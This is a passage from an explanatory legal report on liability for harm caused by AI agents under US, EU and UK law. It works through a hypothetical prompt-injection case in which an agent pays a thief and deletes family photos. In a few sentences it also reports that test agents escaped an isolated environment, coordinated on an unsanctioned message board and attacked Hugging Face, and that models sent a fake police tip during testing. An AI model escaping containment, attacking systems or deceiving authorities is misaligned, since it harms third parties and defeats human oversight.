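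Many states also don't allow negligence claims for *pure economic loss*, which is lost money that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property. Courts adopted this rule partly because one careless act can cost many people money, and partly because they expect people to deal with financial risks in their contracts. The rule varies between states. In 2009, a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law rejected banks' negligence claims against the retailer TJX after hackers stole payment-card data from its systems. In 2013, another appeals court, applying New Jersey law, let similar claims go ahead against the payment processor Heartland. Some states also make exceptions when the two sides have a special relationship.

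### Is an agent a product?

Product liability appeals to plaintiffs because in principle they don't have to prove carelessness. They must show that the defendant was in the business of supplying the product and that the product was already defective when supplied. In practice, such a claim often differs little from negligence, because in many states a plaintiff who alleges a design defect must show that the maker could feasibly have chosen a safer design.

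The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent had too few guardrails, didn't ask for human approval before high-stakes actions, or hadn't been tested for foreseeable misuse. Plaintiffs could also argue that the company gave too little warning of the agent's limitations. That argument is weaker against a company such as OpenAI, which warns its users about prompt injection at length.

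Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have only begun to decide whether AI software counts as a product. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge held that the app could be a product and that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

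The judge also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. A plaintiff could use that theory against a company that supplies the model inside somebody else's agent. But *Garcia* is a weak precedent. One trial judge made the ruling early in the case, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

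The distinction between design and expression should help people harmed by agents. A chatbot causes harm through its words, so the company can argue that the lawsuit targets speech. That argument is much harder to make when an agent sends money or deletes a file.

Add-ons complicate the question of who made the product. A company that assembles a product is normally liable for the defective parts it builds in. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that this rule assumes someone chose the parts in advance, whereas an AI agent may pick other companies' agents while it works. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never chose. If a user installed the add-on, the developer can argue that the user assembled the product.

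Strict product liability generally applies only to businesses, so a hobbyist who gives away an add-on would probably escape it. Courts disagree about companies that run marketplaces. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another seller listed. A year later the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't the seller of a remote control that an outside merchant sold through its site. Courts could disagree in the same way about an app store that distributes an agent, and the argument over Section 230 would also apply.

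### Whose agent is it?

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. An estate agent or a sales representative may be one. Courts probably won't treat software as a legal person that can itself be an agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects them to ask whether the person or company that deployed the software authorised what it did.

A plaintiff can prove this in several ways. The principal may have given the software *actual authority* through instructions or settings, or by repeatedly letting it do the same kind of task. The software may have had *apparent authority* if the principal's behaviour led an outsider to reasonably believe that it had permission. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may also be treated as having authorised it, which is called *ratification*. It would be harder to argue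 that Andrew, the gym-goer, ratified the cancellation his agent reported, because he told the agent to undo it.

Agency law therefore mostly helps outsiders, and it can hurt users. If an agent orders the wrong sofa, the shop can point to the permission the customer gave the agent. If a user clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt, that click could become evidence that they authorised everything the agent did afterwards. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. It is less clear whether a customer has agreed to a website's terms when only their agent saw them.

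*Mobley v. Workday* shows how agency law can apply to a software company. Workday sells employers a system that screens job applicants, and Derek Mobley claimed that it discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. Under this theory, the legal agent is the company, which can be directly liable even though its customers deployed the software.

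*Mobley* relies on discrimination laws that expressly cover an employer's agents, and no comparable law covers paying bills. A user could still try to extend *Mobley* by arguing that the agent maker acts as their legal agent when its software handles their money, and so owes them the same care and loyalty a human agent would. This would be a new argument, and the agent maker would reply that it only sold a tool.

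Companies have had less success blaming the software itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the airline responsible for the wrong information the chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. American courts don't have to follow that decision, but they would probably reject the argument too.

### Contracts and consumer protection

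Contract law avoids the problem of pure economic loss because it lets people recover money they lost through a broken promise, but only from the company that made the promise. For most users that company is the agent maker, which usually promises little in its terms and caps damages. Courts may be sceptical of a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed and controlled, but users can't count on that. A bystander normally has no contract with anyone involved.

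Contracts matter more between businesses. An agent maker that has to compensate its users might recover the money from its model provider if their contract includes an indemnity. Model providers may also require their business customers to keep a "human in the loop". This requirement could encourage agent makers to add confirmation prompts even when users are unlikely to read them.

Every state also prohibits deceptive business practices, and many prohibit unfair ones. A plaintiff typically has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly, and that the plaintiff lost money as a result. These laws work best against a company that advertises an agent as safe for banking while knowing it has a serious flaw. They are less useful against general boasts about what an agent can do, which courts usually consider too vague to be promises about safety.

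Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed while Washington is gridlocked. He earns his living from such cases, but these laws do have practical advantages. A state attorney general can sue over thousands of losses that are each too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, though consumers can't sue under the same federal law themselves.

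### Hacking and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, on which Amazon relied against Perplexity, makes hacking a crime and lets some victims sue. It requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, so it works well against a thief who plants a hostile instruction but badly against a company whose agent breaks into a computer when nobody there wanted it to.

The law professor Paul Ohm told senators on September 30 that this requirement could prevent prosecutors from using hacking laws in some cases, because legislators wrote it with human offenders in mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he suggested using state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers instead. The act also expressly bars civil suits over negligent software design, so a victim whose only complaint is that a company built its agent carelessly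 has to use another law.

### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to model providers, agent makers and users. If someone sued a user over an email their agent had sent, the user couldn't argue in defense that the agent had acted on its own.

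Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen what happened, or that someone else was at fault. The law gives victims no new right to compensation, so they still have to prove negligence, a defect or another basis for their claim.

AB 316 may therefore change little. Courts rarely let a company escape liability by blaming its own machine, and Air Canada's failed defense suggests they would have rejected the same argument about AI even without the law. A company can also still make a similar argument, that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. But AB 316 does stop defendants from using an agent's autonomy as a defense in itself, which could shorten some cases.

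Srinivasan objects that AB 316 assumes one AI system with an identifiable developer. Suppose one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third, and harm results from the combination. She argues the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The better reading is that all of them lose it, since each developed or used an AI system. But AB 316 doesn't help a court divide the damages among them, and without records of what passed between the agents, a plaintiff may be unable to show which one caused the harm. Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff and a verifiable identity for each agent. She also wants legislators to set a rule for dividing liability, such as presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise.

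### What Ruth could recover

Ruth's best defendant is AgentCo. She could argue that it was negligent to leave the account number out of the payment prompt and to let its agent permanently delete files without asking. But many courts would treat her $1,800 as pure economic loss and reject a negligence or product-liability claim for it, however careless AgentCo had been, unless she persuaded them that a company handling her money owed her a special duty. Her claim for the photographs is stronger if the court accepts that digital files are property, on which courts have disagreed, but family pictures have little market value. A contract claim would avoid the economic-loss problem but be subject to AgentCo's $240 cap, and a consumer-law claim would need a misleading statement. ModelCo might be liable as the maker of a defective component, following *Garcia*, but she would have to prove a defect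 in the model. RegistryCo and PlatformCo would rely on Section 230. AddOnDev would owe her everything if he is the thief, but she can't find him. In California, AB 316 would stop AgentCo from blaming the AI, but AgentCo could still blame the permissions Ruth gave it. Ruth still owes the plumber for his work. Her remaining option is BankCo, which is subject to separate rules on payments.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

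The weaknesses of existing law became a political issue after July 2026, when OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

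Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). President Trump has rejected new safeguards but said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On September 29, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but an injured person could not enforce them in court.

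On October 9 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The warning didn't specify what would happen to a company that ignored it.

There is a serious argument for the administration's position. Congress writes rules slowly, and officials may not know which precautions will matter next year, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for the right precautions itself. This works only if existing law would make the company pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that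 courts haven't settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

Weil's warning applies most clearly to crimes that require intent. A hospital patient injured after an agent shut down the hospital's computers could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent to harm. For a consumer who has lost only money, the rule on pure economic loss may be a bigger obstacle than the intent requirement. Bessent and Sacks's approach would work better for such consumers if Congress or the states changed that rule, but then it would no longer rely on existing law alone.

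It can also be unclear which company counts as the creator. Lior thinks that frontier labs, which train the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should bear a share if their choices contribute to the harm. That fits the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI was running its own agents. It fits Ruth's case less well, because AgentCo designed the prompt and the file permission. The companies behind dots and Muse each make both the model and the agent, so a plaintiff doesn't have to choose between a model maker and an agent maker.

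Ohm asked Congress to go further than the White House wants. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death from such incidents, but this wouldn't cover stolen money.

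### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create civil and criminal liability for both developers and operators of agents that hack. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and Murphy said executives might go to jail.

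For developers, this standard is close to negligence. It is stricter than the one Hawley outlined days earlier, when Roll Call reported that he wanted companies to be liable for "reckless" design. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. Operators would face a more lenient test. According to 葉, they would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses. An ordinary user who didn't know their agent could break into a gym's booking system should therefore not be liable, but one who told it to carry on after learning what it was doing might be.

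葉's summary lists no exemption for open-source developers, so OpenClaw's foundation or the publisher of a free model could face the same duty as OpenAI. "Reasonable" safeguards might be less extensive for a small project. The duty would also be hard to meet once other people could download the software and remove its safeguards.

The bill probably wouldn't help Ruth much, because it covers hacking and her agent used access that she had given it. AgentCo could argue that the agent misused her account but didn't break into anything.

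Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse reported only that they had announced plans to do so. Hawley's press release, as republished by Targeted News Service, also used the word "announced".

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers took reasonable care. This is strict liability, which Calo doubts courts would adopt on their own. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The person on the gym's waitlist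 is plainly a third party, but Ruth may not be if the term excludes the agent's own users.

The draft is aimed at developers, so its effect would depend heavily on who counts as one. If only companies that train models count, AgentCo could escape strict liability for a prompt it designed badly. A volunteer could have to pay for a stranger's losses, even after taking care, if the term includes anyone who writes agent software. Limiting liability to commercial activity would protect the volunteer, but a company could then try to move risky work into a non-profit project.

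An older bill would suit Ruth better than either of these. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems in general and isn't limited to hacking. The text published by Congress includes a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", so it could restrict clauses such as AgentCo's $240 cap. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, and individuals could sue in federal court.

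| Bill | Who could be liable | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowledge for operators | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict liability | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Product liability | Introduced 2025 |

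### Could Congress override the states?

Most of the law that Ruth could use comes from the states, so she could lose some of it if Congress set a single national rule for AI. Several draft bills would override, or *preempt*, at least some state laws. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte released one called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

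According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), that draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for noncompliance. These rules deal mainly with catastrophic risks and wouldn't give a consumer like Ruth her money back. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI's risks cross state lines and that protection shouldn't depend on where people live. Opponents want states to keep the lead on AI protections. The draft would leave some state AI laws alone, including California's rules on chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

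In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care could help victims more than the state laws it replaced, but only if they could sue companies that breached it. If only the government could enforce the duty, people would lose state protections without gaining a new way to recover their losses.

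The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, is an example of narrower preemption. It would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm and would override certain state AI rules. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill would let states give people stronger protection, and that one clause may preserve much general state law, such as consumer protection law.

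That difference matters because negligence, contract and consumer law apply to every business, while AB 316 applies only to AI. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific rules might remove AB 316 and let AgentCo blame its agent again, but Ruth could still bring all her claims under those general laws. A federal law that also shielded AI companies from general state law would leave her with almost nothing to sue under unless Congress created a replacement.

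## Who is liable in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

In the EU, Ruth would have a better claim for her photographs than in most American states, because new rules let people get compensation when defective software destroys their private files. The rules apply from December 9, 2026, and don't cover stolen money on its own. Most of the United Kingdom keeps an older law that may not cover software.

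### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law written for physical goods and imposes strict liability on the makers of defective products. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts operating systems, apps and AI systems as products, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. Muse, dots and the program on Ruth's laptop are therefore all products.

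However, the directive does not count information, such as media files, e-books and bare source code, as a product. This could matter for add-ons, because many skills contain only ordinary language. Such a skill is probably better classed as software, since an agent carries out its instructions instead of just displaying them, but its author could argue that it is information, like a recipe. The directive is too new for any court to have decided.

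The manufacturer is whoever develops a product or sells it under their own name, so a company that puts its brand on an agent built by someone else is liable too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point to businesses planning to sell agents. In Ruth's case, the manufacturer is AgentCo.

### Which losses count

The directive protects people, not companies, and only against certain kinds of harm.

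| Loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that a doctor certifies | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used at home, or both at home and for work | Yes |
| Private files destroyed with no backup | Yes |
| Destroyed files that the owner also used for work | No |
| Money lost without any of the harms above | No |
| Leaked messages | No, though data protection law may give a separate claim |

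Ruth's photographs fit the third row. The directive gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example. She couldn't claim for any pictures she had also used in her work, and she would have no financial loss if she could restore the files for free.

How much she would receive is less certain. The directive covers the cost of recovering the files, such as a specialist's fee, but each country decides how to calculate compensation and whether to pay for distress. If nobody can recover the photographs, a court might find that they were irreplaceable but had almost no market value. The new rules remove a €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so small claims will no longer fail because of their size.

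The stolen $1,800 is probably pure economic loss, which can't support a claim under the directive by itself. But the directive does cover financial losses that result from corrupted private data. Her lawyer could argue that the theft was such a loss if the agent had changed the account number in the invoice saved on her laptop and then paid from the altered copy. A court could well reject this as a way around the exclusion of pure economic loss. The argument wouldn't work if the agent had only typed the wrong number into the bank's website.

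Bystanders can claim without a contract, but they also need a covered loss. Neither the plumber, who is only owed money, nor the person on the gym's waitlist, who lost only a place in a class, has one.

### When is an agent defective?

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. As with negligence in the United States, a single successful prompt injection probably wouldn't prove a claim. Ruth would have a stronger argument against the design. She could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent to ask before permanently deleting family photographs, particularly when its task is to pay a bill.

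Several parts of the directive would help her. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, including lapses of concentration, so AgentCo couldn't assume that users would study every prompt. They must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, which would include add-ons. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which would be useful if an agent went beyond its instructions when no attacker was involved.

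Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so an agent maker can't escape liability just by telling users about prompt injection. It also can't limit its liability under the directive by contract, so AgentCo's $240 cap wouldn't apply to the claim for the photographs, and OpenAI's clause making users responsible for their dots' actions couldn't defeat a similar claim.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is unlikely to help with prompt injection, because agent makers have discussed it publicly for years and the defence doesn't cover known defects, even those that nobody can fully fix. Countries may remove the defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do without it while Germany keeps it for most products.

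If the agent was defective, AgentCo couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the thief. It could try to blame Ruth, since courts may reduce compensation when the victim was careless. AgentCo would point out that she accepted a broad file permission and had no backup. The directive's example of carelessness is failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Accepting a permission that AgentCo offered seems less blameworthy.

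The directive doesn't require companies to supply updates. A manufacturer normally has a defence if its product became defective only after going on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing security update it could have supplied. If AgentCo learned of a new attack and left its agent unprotected, it couldn't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when Ruth installed it.

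### Proving a claim

Ruth would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. AgentCo would hold most of the evidence. Once she showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order AgentCo to disclose relevant material, such as logs and test results, in a form she could understand. AgentCo could also request evidence from her, including any record of what she had approved.

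The court must presume that the product was defective in four situations:

- The company doesn't disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to provide.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

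The last of these suits AI cases because the claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works or why its workings make proof difficult. Ruth might not need it, because deleting photographs while paying a plumber looks like an obvious malfunction. AgentCo could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that she had asked the agent to clear out her photographs.

These rules may differ between countries. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals would require less than "excessive" difficulty. The directive doesn't clearly allow that, so courts may have to decide whether those versions are valid.

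### Components, add-ons and app stores

The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Ruth could therefore also claim against ModelCo and recover the full amount from either company. The two companies would then settle how to share the cost. ModelCo would have a good defence if the defect lay in AgentCo's design, for example if AgentCo's program let the model delete files unchecked.

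Liability for add-ons is harder to assign because the user installs them. AgentCo is liable for a defective add-on only if it supplied the add-on or consented to its integration. Simply making the connection technically possible, or not forbidding it, doesn't count as consent. By contrast, in the directive's example of a smart television presented as including a video app, the television's maker is liable for the app even if the customer has to download it from another company's website.

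An agent maker that advertises thousands of add-ons as a feature looks more like the television maker than one that only lets users load files. This distinction may encourage agent makers to avoid involvement with registries instead of helping to check the add-ons listed there. The incentive is limited, though, because an agent that can't withstand foreseeable hostile add-ons may itself be defective.

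App stores have much lighter duties. An online marketplace can be liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a seller under its control, is supplying the product. But it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company established in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. PlatformCo could name AgentCo if AgentCo were based in the EU. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or, in some cases, its authorised representative. The marketplace rule probably wouldn't cover RegistryCo, because it applies to marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, and RegistryCo lists free files.

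### Where and when the directive applies

The directive originally covered products first supplied after December 9. In May, the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to after December 8, so products first supplied on December 9 are included. Anything placed on the market earlier stays under the 1985 rules.

OpenAI brought dots to more European users on December 2, a week before the start date of the directive's new rules. A later update that substantially modifies an agent could bring it under those rules, because the directive treats the modified version as newly supplied. It is less clear whether the rules apply when someone signs up in January for an unchanged cloud agent that was already on sale, since the user receives no separate copy whose supply could be dated.

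A directive also generally has to become national law before a consumer can rely on it against a company. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this process and 12 other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, a ministry draft had gone through consultation, but the government had still not produced a bill by December 4.

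If Ruth lived in a country that missed the deadline, a court would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as it could. The court might then be able to treat her agent as a product, but it would have more difficulty finding a right to compensation for lost data in a law that doesn't contain one.

### Recovering the money by other routes

Since the directive doesn't affect other kinds of claim, Ruth could try to recover the $1,800 under contract law. EU rules on digital products require the software a consumer buys to be as secure as the consumer can reasonably expect, and national law determines the damages. In Germany, a business that breaks a contract normally has to pay damages unless it proves it wasn't at fault. AgentCo would invoke its $240 cap, but under EU law an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer. Her claim against BankCo would depend on separate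 European payment rules.

National courts can also hold companies responsible for what their AI produces. In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is responsible for its AI-written search summaries. The ruling makes it harder for a company to treat its AI's output as somebody else's content. It doesn't settle who pays when an agent sends money to a thief, because it covers information given to a reader, not actions taken by an agent.

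A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

### What the AI Act requires

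The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give victims a right to compensation, so it doesn't replace liability rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains how the Act divides duties among the model provider; the *system provider*, which turns a model into a product; and the *deployer*, which uses that product under its own authority. AgentCo is the system provider in Ruth's case.

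Ruth isn't a deployer, because the act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. This is fairer to her than industry frameworks that could treat her as the agent's accountable owner. But a business that uses a high-risk system has to monitor it and arrange human oversight, and nobody takes over those duties when a consumer uses an agent at home.

Most of the act's duties for system providers apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI intended for any of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Paying a plumber doesn't obviously fit any of them. But an agent that can do a wide range of tasks could also screen job applicants or mark exams, which are uses within the listed areas.

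According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines from May count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer won't be enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Agent makers that advertise their products as able to handle everything may therefore have to narrow their claims or accept stricter duties.

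Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks continuously and make their systems accurate, consistent, robust and secure. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the accuracy and consistency requirements suit agents poorly, because many of their tasks have no single correct result. The criticism is fair for a request such as "sort out my inbox", but less so for payments, where an account number is either right or wrong.

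Providers of the most capable models have separate duties, whether or not the finished agent is high-risk. They must assess *systemic* risks, which are those serious enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should test their models as parts of agents with tools, and always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Theft from one person isn't on that list, but a flaw that let criminals take over millions of agents might qualify as systemic.

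The act relies on these parties to share information, because none of them knows all the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that passing risk to people who lack practical control can undermine safety. That warning applies well to contracts that require consumers to supervise their agents.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, but claimants can't rely on the high-risk rules for this until they apply.

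### Security duties for software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will probably do more than the AI Act for the security of ordinary agents, because its coverage doesn't depend on whether an agent is high-risk. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including cloud functions that a product needs in order to work. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, turn on safe settings by default, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

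Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and tell affected users. Some companies paid researchers who found prompt injection attacks but didn't publicise the flaws. Had the reporting rule applied earlier, it might have made them disclose some of these flaws, but not those that only researchers had demonstrated.

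Manufacturers must also take care when they build other people's software into their products. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software* explains that a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component should inform its maintainers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, but a breach could also help a victim sue, because breaking these safety rules can support a presumption that the product was defective.

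The act places lighter duties on *open-source stewards*, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* also sets out some reporting duties, including for severe incidents that affect the systems stewards provide for developing the software. Stewards don't face the act's fines. OpenClaw's foundation might be a steward, depending on whether the project is intended for commercial use.

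### When open-source authors are exempt

All three EU laws treat some open-source software leniently, but their criteria differ. inno3's *Open source and AI* notes that a developer exempt from one law may still be subject to another.

| Law | What the exemption mainly depends on | Who can still have duties |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Supplying the software outside a commercial activity | A company that builds the free software into its product |
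| Cyber Resilience Act | Supplying the software outside a commercial activity | Stewards, which have lighter duties |
| AI Act | The licence and what the developer publishes | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models |

Under the Product Liability Directive, a hobbyist who publishes an add-on for free isn't liable for its defects, and neither, in principle, is a non-profit organisation. Putting the code in a public repository doesn't change that. But if AgentCo built the same add-on into its product, AgentCo would be liable for the add-on's defects.

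Free software still counts as commercial, and so falls outside the exemption, if users supply personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act also treats paid business editions and services sold through the software as commercial. The publisher of money-radar, the free ClawHub skill that earned hidden commission, would therefore struggle to claim an exemption. Even so, a user who lost money by following the skill's advice couldn't recover the loss under the Product Liability Directive.

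If AddOnDev was a hobbyist and a thief took over their account, the exemption should protect AddOnDev from strict liability, but the thief could still be sued for fraud under national law.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive. It imposes strict liability for defective goods, but lawyers doubt that it covers downloaded software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive because it still follows some EU rules on goods. A user in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim for deleted photographs than one in London.

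In London, Ruth's best claim would be under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. If software that a business supplies damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented this, the business must repair the damage or pay compensation. This seems to cover her photographs, though AgentCo might argue that photographs she took herself aren't "digital content", which the act defines as data produced and *supplied* in digital form.

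The act also requires paid-for software to be of satisfactory quality. If AgentCo's agent didn't meet that standard, Ruth could claim the stolen $1,800 as damages for breach of contract, and AgentCo couldn't use its cap to limit that liability. She would have to persuade a court that a payment prompt without an account number, or an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, is unsatisfactory. The missing account number is again the better argument, since AgentCo would reply to the other that no agent can resist every attack.

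A negligence claim for the money would be harder. English courts, like many American ones, usually don't compensate for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant's finances. Reed and colleagues add that liability depends on whether people could foresee the risk and what precautions they took, so they aren't liable for every failure of a machine or a human agent. They also cite research suggesting that many AI errors may be unforeseeable, but AgentCo would struggle to argue that about prompt injection.

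The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, published guidance in 2026 on how consumer law applies to AI agents. A business has to follow that law whether an employee or an AI agent deals with the customer. A shop whose agent invents a discount or hides a fee can't avoid responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the agent. Agent makers have customers too, so they mustn't mislead people about how safe their products are. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law and order them to compensate customers.

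## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money?

Banks already refund many stolen payments, so Ruth would ask BankCo for her $1,800. Those refunds depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and an agent makes that hard to establish. BankCo can see that someone used Ruth's login to send $1,800 to a particular account, but not that she had asked her agent to pay a plumber. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a banking conference report from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes the same problem with shopping agents.

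### The American rule on unauthorised transfers

In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their bank accounts. It covers debit cards and most online transfers, but generally not wire transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

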